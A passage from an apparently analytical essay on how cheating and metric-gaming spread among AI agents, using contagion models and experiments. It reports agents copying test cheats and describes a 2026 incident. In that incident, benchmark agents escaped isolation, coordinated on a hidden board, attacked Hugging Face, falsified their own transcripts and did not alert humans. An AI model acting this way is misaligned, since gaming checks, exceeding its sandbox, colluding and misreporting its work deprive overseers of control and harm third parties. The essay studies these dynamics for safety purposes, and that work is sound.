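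The calculation also assumes that agents start each round with no memory of the last. Vaid tested this by giving agents a second problem with an empty record. Of those that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem, 70% cheated on the second in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. When new agents took over with only the first agents' notes, 39% cheated. Agents that keep their conversations could therefore continue to cheat after the examples are gone, but replacing them with new agents would remove most of this effect.

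### How warnings could create a tipping point

Honest agents can discourage cheating by warning their teammates. When the record showed a cheat without labels, 54 of 84 agents cheated. After an honest agent named the faulty test and the rule in the team chat, only 18 did. A message from the cheater endorsing the cheat had no effect. Warnings worked less well in the record, where a note above an honest agent's code reduced copying only from 81 of 84 agents to 78.

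The warning was much less effective if the record labelled the cheat as accepted. With that label, 82% of agents still cheated after the warning, compared with 20% when the identical cheat had no label. A second warning reduced cheating further, at least when the cheat was unlabelled. In an experiment with one unlabelled cheat among the work of six teammates, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

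These results suggest a feedback that the response curves above leave out. If honest agents post warnings, a team with more cheats has fewer warnings. Suppose again that each agent sees three teammates and that every honest one posts a warning. An agent that sees one cheat then sees two warnings, and an agent that sees two cheats sees only one.

With unlabelled cheats, two warnings reduced cheating to 2 in 80, far below the limit of one-third for a single cheat. With accepted cheats, 82% cheated despite one warning, above the two-thirds required for two cheats. Each half of the criterion therefore seems to hold, but under different labels. A team could have two stable states if two warnings also kept most agents from copying one accepted cheat, but Vaid tested two warnings only with unlabelled cheats.

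It is also unclear how many agents would warn their teammates unprompted, because in these experiments a model wrote each warning from a fixed prompt. The high state would be easier to sustain if agents stayed silent once their teammates' cheats had been accepted, and it might not exist if one or two always spoke up.

### One planted cheat among 256 agents

To test whether cheating could spread from one agent through a large organisation, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. In each network, one agent was planted to always cheat and 64 were planted to always submit honest code. The other 191 were live agents that could choose whether to cheat. Every agent saw the previous code of six neighbours, without labels showing whether it had been accepted or rejected.

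Half of the designs used a grid network in which an agent's neighbours were also neighbours of each other. The rest used random links instead of this clustering. The planted honest agents either stayed silent or posted warnings about the faulty test.

On one problem, when the honest agents stayed silent, the share of live agents cheating rose every round, from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. With warnings, the share was 12% after the same three rounds. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others.

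Copying cannot explain most of the initial 11%. The planted cheater had six neighbours, who made up at most 3% of the live agents, so at least 8% of the others must have cheated without seeing anyone cheat. But they had seen honest code fail, which alone led 14% of agents to cheat in the separate experiment with failing teammates. The later rise to 30% probably came from both copying and more cheating of this kind.

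The gap between 44% and 2% is weaker evidence of copying than the experiments with planted records, because agents did not get cheating neighbours at random after the first round. If a problem is tempting to cheat on, both an agent and its neighbours are more likely to cheat. The 2% must also be an average that includes other rounds or conditions, since agents without a cheating neighbour cheated at least four times as often at the start of the silent networks.

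On another problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Vaid counts each agent once per round, so this number corresponds to four networks over four rounds. These were probably separate networks, each with its own planted cheater, rather than the same agents moving on after cheating on the earlier problem. The result is therefore weak evidence on whether a cheating habit fades, but it shows how much the spread depends on the task, even with the same model and rule.

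This contrast does not show two stable states either. The networks began with the same number of planted cheats but worked on different problems, so the problem could explain the different outcomes. On the problem where nobody cheated, a single exposure clearly had little effect, but several together might have had a larger one. Planting 100 cheaters in the same kind of network would show whether cheating can spread from a larger start when it could not spread from one cheat.

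On the problem where cheating grew, four rounds were too few to show where the share of cheating agents would settle, and Vaid did not start any networks above 30% to see whether they would fall back. The 44% rate also combines agents with one cheating neighbour and those with four or five. Breaking it down by the number of cheating neighbours would give a response curve for the networks and show whether copying accelerates once several neighbours cheat.

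Cheating reached 34% in the random networks and 26% in the clustered ones. A simple contagion should spread more easily through random links, since in a cluster the same agents keep exposing each other. A complex contagion often spreads better in clusters, where an agent is more likely to see several cheats at once. The difference hints at simple contagion, but Vaid warns that the experiment had little power to detect an effect of network shape.

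### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages on an unsanctioned board, and about 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour and published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

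The attack grew out of metric-gaming. The benchmark's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of its targets are impossible to exploit in the intended way, so many agents had no honest way to pass, as with the faulty tests in Vaid's experiments. The agents that met on the board looked for a general way to fool the automated scorer, and most of those that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information about how the scorer worked.

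The attack spread fast enough to look like contagion. On 11 July, participation among agents on the board rose from about 20% to over 90% after one agent confirmed that it had accessed data on a Hugging Face server. Agents that discovered the board during this period usually joined quickly. One agent acknowledged that the attack was outside the scope of its task but continued because the task was impossible and its "peers" were "doing it".

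But participation would have jumped in the same way if agents had responded only to news of the breakthrough, without copying what was common. The breakthrough made joining more promising for every agent, whatever share had already joined, which means it raised Δ(x) at every x.

The agents' stated reasons also mostly concerned the expected benefit. Wijk and colleagues used AI agents to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. Of these, 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 wanted a solution or records of other agents' attempts. Only 21 mentioned helping their peers or the collective. The categories overlap, and the investigators did not have time to check the classifications carefully. Written reasons can also omit the real cause of a decision, so the low number does not show that peers had little influence.

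Some agents joined because others assigned them work. A quarter of the 100 mentioned an assignment or a division of labour, and 9 of the 30 agents in a separate random sample had at some point received work that originated with a single coordinating agent. An agent that accepts an assignment is following a request rather than imitating success. Anderson reports in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that OpenAI believes training models to work as subagents contributed to this deference.

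The agents also chose to join the board, and Anderson points out that they were unlikely to find it unless they were already exploring ways to cheat. They may have been unusually easy to persuade, much as firms willing to hire from Stratton Oakmont may already have employed dishonest advisers. The 700 participants were a few per cent of all the agents that OpenAI launched, so the 90% rate doesn't measure how an average agent would have responded to the same messages.

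Even within the board, similar behaviour did not always spread by copying. Agents began to create mailboxes where others could leave them messages. One agent made a mailbox that nobody used, and about five hours later another seems to have had the same idea independently. The first copying the investigators found came later, when an agent inspected another's mailbox, described it in its reasoning as a new convention and copied the pattern. Tracing individual transcripts gives better evidence of imitation than the participation rate.

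Some practices spread much further than others. A technique for falsifying parts of an agent's own transcript was available on the board, but only about 7% of the agents in the dataset used it successfully, far fewer than joined the attack. Trying it could crash an agent's run, which may have discouraged others. Exposure to a practice was evidently not enough for most agents to adopt it.

Restraint also passed from one agent to another, but rarely. One agent asked the board whether it should email the owner of a private dataset. Another objected on ethical grounds, and the first agent dropped the idea. A different agent refused to join the attack because it considered the activity malicious. Wijk and colleagues found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none did.

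The incident suggests one way gaming could become more worthwhile as it spreads. Agents on the board shared discoveries, tools and credentials, so each new participant could make the others more effective. The investigators think the group reached milestones that no single agent of similar ability could have reached. An agent might then gain enough from cheating to continue when it is one of several hundred, but not when it is alone, which is the pattern that two stable states require.

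It is uncertain how strong this effect was. Anderson cites Anthropic results in which groups of agents found about as many software vulnerabilities as agents working separately did for the same amount of text processed, but expects coordination to matter more in real attacks. To help the other agents, some agents on the board also ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own scores. A model of the incident would therefore have to include benefits to the group in an agent's payoff, or explain this behaviour by deference to the agents that asked for it.

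Agents were already leaving each other messages in June. On 6 July, OpenAI switched to a fresh copy of the system the agents were using, which erased those messages. It restarted the experiments on 7 July, and by the next evening agents had set up new message boards. In this small test, the group restarted without unsanctioned communication but did not stay that way, so that state does not seem to have been stable under those conditions.

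The attack ended too abruptly to show whether high participation was stable. Early on 12 July, many agents stopped running at once, including the attack's main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think an external process probably shut them down. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day. To test for a second stable state, someone would have had to remove only some of the participants and let the rest continue.

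## How a population moves from one state to the other

A population can leave a stable state in three ways. A group that never changes its behaviour can push the population past the tipping point, chance can carry it there if the population is small, or conditions can change so that the state no longer exists. In each case, gaming can stay high after the cause has gone. The closest evidence for lasting shifts among AI agents comes from groups of agents that chose between two opinions and had no metric to game.

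### Two stable states among AI agents

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, studied groups of 50 agents, with each group running on a single language model. At each step, a program picked one agent at random, showed it which of two opinions each of the other agents supported, and asked which one it wanted to support. The agents had no memory and did not see their own previous choice. De Marzo and colleagues tested nine models on 100 pairs of opinions, from pizza or pasta to gun control or gun rights.

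On one pair, about how to classify gender, groups running Google's Gemma 3 27B had a clear favourite. When support was evenly split at the start, the groups consistently moved towards the favourite. When only 30% supported it, some groups ended up almost unanimously for it and others almost unanimously against it. When only 10% supported it, virtually all groups ended up against it. But on renewable energy or fossil fuels, groups running the same model moved to renewable energy from every starting point.

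Let x be the share of agents that support the first opinion. For almost all models and pairs, the probability that an agent supports it closely follows

P(x) = ½ · [1 + tanh(β(2x − 1 + h))]

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The number β measures how strongly agents follow the majority, and h measures their own preference for the first opinion. The steepest slope of this curve is β. By the slope test, a group therefore has only one stable state if β is 1 or less. If β is larger than 1, it has two as long as the preference is weak enough:

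|h| < √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) · artanh √(1 − 1/β)

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. For β = 2, the limit is 0.27. If h is 0.1, the stable states are then at about 3% and 99% support for the preferred opinion, with a tipping point at 40%.

More than 60% of opinion pairs met the condition for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and about 30% for GPT-5 mini. To check the prediction, De Marzo and colleagues tested 20 random pairs for each model, starting groups with 95% of agents holding the opinion they did not prefer. The groups generally kept that opinion when the formula predicted two stable states and switched to the preferred one when it predicted a single stable state.

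De Marzo and colleagues did not study metric-gaming, since their agents received no score and neither opinion counted as cheating. They use "collective misalignment" to mean that a group settles on the opposite of what it would choose from an even start. Their study shows that AI agents can conform strongly enough to produce two stable states, but it does not show that agents conform in the same way when they decide whether to cheat. In Vaid's experiments, the first accepted cheat had the largest effect, whereas agents choosing opinions respond most strongly when the group is fairly evenly divided.

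Five versions of the instructions all produced the same S-shaped curve, but the numbers changed enough that some pairs had two stable states under one wording and only one under another. Agents in larger groups, of up to 500, followed the majority at least as strongly as those in smaller groups and tended to have weaker preferences of their own. Within each of three model families, the larger model usually conformed more, though the difference was large in only one family.

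*One Axis, No Brake* (2026) applies a similar idea to questions with a right answer. It models agents that adopt the majority answer, giving more weight to confident agents. If every wrong agent gives the same answer and is as confident as the right ones, the tipping point is at 50% correct. If only half of the wrong agents share the most common wrong answer, the tipping point falls to a third correct, because the wrong agents are divided. The two stable states follow from the assumption that agents adopt the majority answer.

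### Agents that never change their minds

De Marzo and colleagues tested whether a temporary disturbance could have a lasting effect by adding stubborn agents, which supported one opinion whatever the others did, and later removing them. On the gender question, 35 stubborn agents turned a group of 50 against its preferred opinion, and the group kept its new opinion after they were removed. On renewable energy, even 225 stubborn agents had only a temporary effect.

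The experiment therefore showed both divergence from different starting points and a failure to recover after a disturbance. Schröder and colleagues accept both as conclusive evidence of alternative stable states. A third test gradually changed the number of stubborn agents and then reversed the change. The group switched opinion at a different number of stubborn agents in each direction. This is weaker evidence because agents may have had time for only about one update each at every level, so delay could explain part of the gap.

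De Marzo and colleagues say that "small numbers" of adversarial agents can cause a lasting shift, in some cases fewer than 10%. In the example above, however, the stubborn agents made up 41% of the enlarged group. They link very low thresholds to opinion pairs deep inside the region with two stable states, but their own formula implies otherwise. For agents with no preference, the threshold is 10 stubborn agents per 100 regular ones when β is 1.5, and 32 when β is 3. Strong conformists follow the existing majority, so a small minority has less influence on them.

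Preferences make one direction easier than the other. With β = 2 and h = 0.1, the formula requires 15 stubborn agents to turn a group of 50 away from its preferred opinion, but only 6 to turn it back.

Conventions can be even more lopsided. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024; journal version 2025), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli had randomly paired agents play a naming game in which each chose a letter. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they did not. Each agent saw only its own recent encounters. Because agents gain points only by matching, either letter can become a stable convention, and if only the points mattered, the tipping point would be 50%.

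After a group had settled on one of two letters, the researchers introduced agents committed to the other. In some groups, 2% were enough to overturn the convention, or one agent in a group of 48. In others, it took 67%. Groups running Llama 3.1 70B abandoned the weaker letter without any committed agents, so that convention was not stable for them. For most models, the committed agents had only 30 rounds to overturn the convention, and a smaller share of committed agents might have succeeded with more time.

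These thresholds vary more than the usual estimates for people. Flint Ashery and colleagues cite theoretical values of 10% to 40% and a laboratory result of 25%, although in some real-world accounts successful minorities were as small as 0.3%. According to *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026), Andreoni and colleagues showed in controlled experiments that measurable features of a population can predict its tipping point.

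How hard a change is also depends on the alternative. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) calculated thresholds for many pairs of words in *Indirect tipping*, using the measured responses of four language models. In populations of one DeepSeek model, 3% of agents could move everyone from one word to another, but the reverse change took more than 63%. Adopting a third word first sometimes reduced the total number of committed agents needed to reach a resistant target, but fewer than 10% of these two-step routes did so. By analogy, an office that would resist outright fabrication might still reach it through a milder form of gaming, though the words in this study had equal payoffs and nobody was cheating.

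Not all groups of AI agents can be captured in this way. In *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026), raising the share of stubborn agents to 10% hardly moved the average opinion and mainly prevented the other agents from agreeing. The outcome depended more on the model's own tendencies and the wording of the prompt.

### Why a minority can be smaller than the tipping point

In the infection model where agents need two exposures, a small group can have a large effect. With the values used earlier, the stable states are 0% and 72% of agents gaming, and the tipping point is 28%. The unit of time is the average period an agent games before giving up, which could be a year.

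Suppose that a share c of the population always games and never gives up. If x is the total share gaming, including this committed group, then

dx/dt = 5x²(1−x) − (x − c)

When c is 5%, gaming settles at 8%, because the committed agents win only a few recruits, who keep giving up gaming. Once c exceeds about 5.7%, the low state disappears. Recruits then add enough examples of gaming to draw in others, and gaming rises above 70%. The committed group can be much smaller than the tipping point because it only has to start this process and keep it from dying out.

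The committed group also has to stay until more than 28% of the other agents are gaming, or the practice fades. A group of 10% needs to stay for about 3.7 years. A group of 6% needs about 25 years, because gaming almost stops growing when it reaches 12%.

In Flint and colleagues' calculations for three competing words, a committed group could often leave early without losing its effect. This was true in 66% to 84% of the cases where a direct change was possible. But in 3% to 13% of cases, leaving early let the third word take over.

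### How chance moves a small group

If honest agents also start gaming spontaneously at a rate ε, the two-exposure model becomes

dx/dt = (1−x)(ε + 5x²) − x

When ε is 0.03, the low state is at about 3.5% gaming, the tipping point at 24% and the high state at 73%. The equation describes averages, so it predicts that a population in the low state stays there forever. In a real group, a few agents may by chance start gaming before others stop. If this continues until 24% are gaming, the group will probably move to the high state.

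A group of 50 usually has one or two gamers, and its tipping point is 12. A group of 500 usually has about 17, and its tipping point is 118. Between the usual level and the tipping point, agents give up gaming faster than others take it up. When 8% of agents are gaming, for example, 1.4 give it up for every one who takes it up. A group of 50 therefore needs a short run of luck to reach its tipping point, while a group of 500 needs a run about ten times as long.

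The probability of such a run is roughly a product of many ratios, one for each additional gamer. Since the number of ratios grows in proportion to the size of the group, the probability shrinks exponentially and the expected wait grows exponentially. For a group of N agents, the wait is roughly proportional to e^(SN), where S is the integral

S = ∫ ln[ x / ((1−x)(ε + 5x²)) ] dx

taken from the low state to the tipping point. The fraction inside the logarithm is the rate at which agents give up gaming divided by the rate at which they start. With ε = 0.03, S is about 0.040, so each additional 100 agents multiplies the expected wait by about 55. Going from 100 agents to 500 makes it almost ten million times as long.

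Chance can also bring a group back, but in this example the high state is farther from the tipping point and harder to leave. Each additional 100 agents multiplies the wait for a return by about 4,000, so a department that slipped into gaming by chance is unlikely to return the same way.

Mathematicians call a state metastable if it lasts for a very long time but not forever. Penafiel and Laxa (2026) proved in *Metastability and phase transition in a social network model with multiple opinions* that such states exist in a model where everyone hears everyone else and strongly follows social pressure. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) uses an equation of the same form as De Marzo and colleagues' and finds that fluctuations blur the sharp transition when the group is finite. In a small team, the odds may therefore change gradually where a large population would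 have a clear tipping point.

Experiments with AI agents show how chance affects which state a group reaches first. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) measured how four models behaved in a naming game with two words, then used those measurements to simulate groups of many sizes. For one pair of words, groups running GPT-4o settled on one particular word in 60% of runs with 3 agents, 72% with 10, 98% with 100 and virtually all with 1,000. For other models and word pairs, the size at which the outcome became certain ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000.

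Mathematical analysis showed that for some pairs of words, consensus on either word was stable, even though large groups always reached the same one. They did so because they all started with empty memories, which led to that state. A researcher would have to start large groups from a different starting point to find the other. Likewise, a hundred large offices that all start honest and stay honest could still have a stable state of high gaming.

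Flint and colleagues also use "misalignment" narrowly, to mean a difference between a group's choices and those of its members. Their agents did not game a metric either, and the simulations tested how groups first reach agreement, not how long they stay in agreement before switching.

### When conditions remove the low state

Even when chance is unlikely to move a large population from one state to the other, a change in conditions can move it. In the same model, for example, pressure to meet targets could increase ε, the rate at which agents start gaming on their own.

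| Spontaneous gaming, ε | Low state | Tipping point | High state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 28% | 72% |
| 0.03 | 3% | 24% | 73% |
| 0.06 | 10% | 17% | 73% |
| 0.07 | none | none | 73% |

As ε rises, the low state and the tipping point approach each other. They meet at 13% gaming when ε is about 0.065. To find this value, set dx/dt to zero and solve for ε:

ε = x/(1−x) − 5x²

The right-hand side rises to 0.065 at x = 0.13, then falls. If ε exceeds 0.065, no low level of gaming is stable, and x rises to the high state.

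Gaming increases slowly just after the low state disappears. If ε jumps from 0 to 0.07 in an honest population, gaming takes about 23 years to pass 28%, and it spends most of that time between 10% and 18%. An organisation that brings ε back to zero before gaming passes 28% will recover without further effort. If it acts later, gaming is already above the tipping point for ε = 0, so it continues to rise to 72% and stays there, even though no one now starts gaming without an example.

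This is hysteresis, meaning that the organisation's state depends on its past as well as its current rules. Someone who compared those rules with an honest competitor's might therefore find no difference.

Whether a population shows hysteresis depends on how it responds to the behaviour. *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (2026) simulated how claims spread through populations of AI agents, based on measured responses. When the pressure to believe was increased and then reduced, belief in some claims followed different paths up and down. With one Mistral model, the area between the two paths was zero for a plausible claim, 0.16 for a borderline one and 0.25 for an implausible one. Agents resisted the implausible claim at first but held on to it once most others believed it. The experiment concerned beliefs, but if cheating works similarly,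 a practice that agents initially find hard to accept may also be the hardest to remove.

### Clusters and random links

The equations so far assume that any agent can meet any other. In most organisations, people mainly see the work of their own team, so the position of the first gamers matters as well as their number.

In a model with 1,000 agents in a ring, each agent sees the two nearest agents on either side. Agents start gaming once two of the four agents they see are gaming, and they never stop. If two adjacent agents start gaming, the next agent on each side sees both of them and joins. The agents just beyond then see two others gaming and join too, and gaming spreads around the ring in about 500 rounds.

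Now suppose the same agents each see four others chosen at random. The two original gamers together have about eight contacts, but the chance that any one agent sees both is less than 2%. Gaming therefore almost always stops at once. Clusters help complex contagion because they give several neighbours the same repeated exposure.

If a single example is enough to make an agent start gaming, gaming spreads much faster through random links than around a ring. On the ring, most of each recruit's contacts are already gaming, so gaming takes about 250 rounds to go all the way around. With random links, each recruit exposes about three new agents, and gaming usually reaches everyone in fewer than ten rounds.

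Clusters can also block complex contagion. If two teams have only one link between them, an agent in the honest team sees at most one outside gamer, so gaming can take over the first team without entering the second. In 2000, Stephen Morris analysed how tightly knit groups stop a behaviour from spreading in this way. In a 2010 online experiment, Damon Centola found that a health behaviour spread further through clustered networks than through random ones.

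The evidence on whether clustered networks help behaviour spread among AI agents is mixed. In the simulations of *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, beliefs spread further through clustered rings than through random networks with the same number of links per agent, as expected of complex contagion. But in Vaid's networks, cheating reached a slightly higher level with random links. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* reports that populations of four out of eight models came to accept false claims through discussion, regardless of network structure. These studies used different tasks, and agents may need several examples to adopt one kind of behaviour but only one to adopt another.

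Networks also affect how an organisation should measure gaming, because a company-wide average can miss a department that has passed the tipping point. If 5% of a company's staff are gaming and they all work in one department with a tenth of the staff, half of that department is gaming. With a tipping point of 28%, the department will move to its high state even if the rest of the company stays honest.

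### What it takes to go back

If a committed group or chance caused the shift, the rules that once supported honesty are still in place, so the organisation has to reduce gaming below the tipping point only once. Removing the agents who started the shift is not enough, because the agents they recruited now copy each other.

To reverse a shift caused by a change in conditions, the organisation first has to restore conditions under which a low-gaming state exists. It then has to push gaming below the tipping point, as in the other cases.

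A crackdown can provide that push. In the two-exposure model with ε = 0, agents normally give up gaming at a rate of 1 per year, and a crackdown temporarily raises this rate. The table shows how long the crackdown must last to bring gaming from 72% to below 28%.

| Rate of giving up during the crackdown | Time needed |
|---|---|
| 1.2 per year | never enough |
| 1.5 per year | 3.0 years |
| 2 per year | 1.2 years |
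| 3 per year | 0.5 years |

A crackdown that doubles the rate for one year reduces gaming to 32%, which is still above the tipping point, so gaming climbs back to 72% once the crackdown ends. If the crackdown had lasted three more months, gaming would have fallen to 25% and then died out under the normal rules.

A weak crackdown fails however long it lasts. At a rate of 1.2 per year, gaming settles at 60% and returns to 72% when the crackdown ends. The high state disappears only when the rate exceeds 1.25. A similar threshold applies when enforcement is overstretched. The firm in the earlier example, which could investigate 5% of its staff, would need the capacity to investigate more than 25% to end full gaming. The firm could return to its usual capacity once gaming had fallen below 20%.

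Agents who refuse to game can also move a population from the high state to the low one. In the two-exposure model, the high state disappears if at least 10.6% of the population never games, because the remaining agents can't supply enough examples to replace those who stop gaming. That is almost twice the 5.7% of committed gamers needed to remove the low state. Once gaming is below the tipping point, the agents who refuse can leave too, and gaming will still fall to the low state.

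An operator of AI agents can also replace them. Starting from 72% gaming, the operator would have to replace about 62% of all agents at once, chosen at random, with new agents that have not yet cheated. Replacing 50% would leave 36% gaming, and the new agents would learn to game from them. If the operator could identify the gaming agents, replacing 45% of the population would be enough. In either case, the operator would also have to remove old cheats from any shared record, because they could still serve as examples.

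Both replacement and crackdowns fail in the long run if the original conditions remain. If ε stays at 0.07, gaming that starts again from zero passes 28% after about 23 years and settles at 73%.
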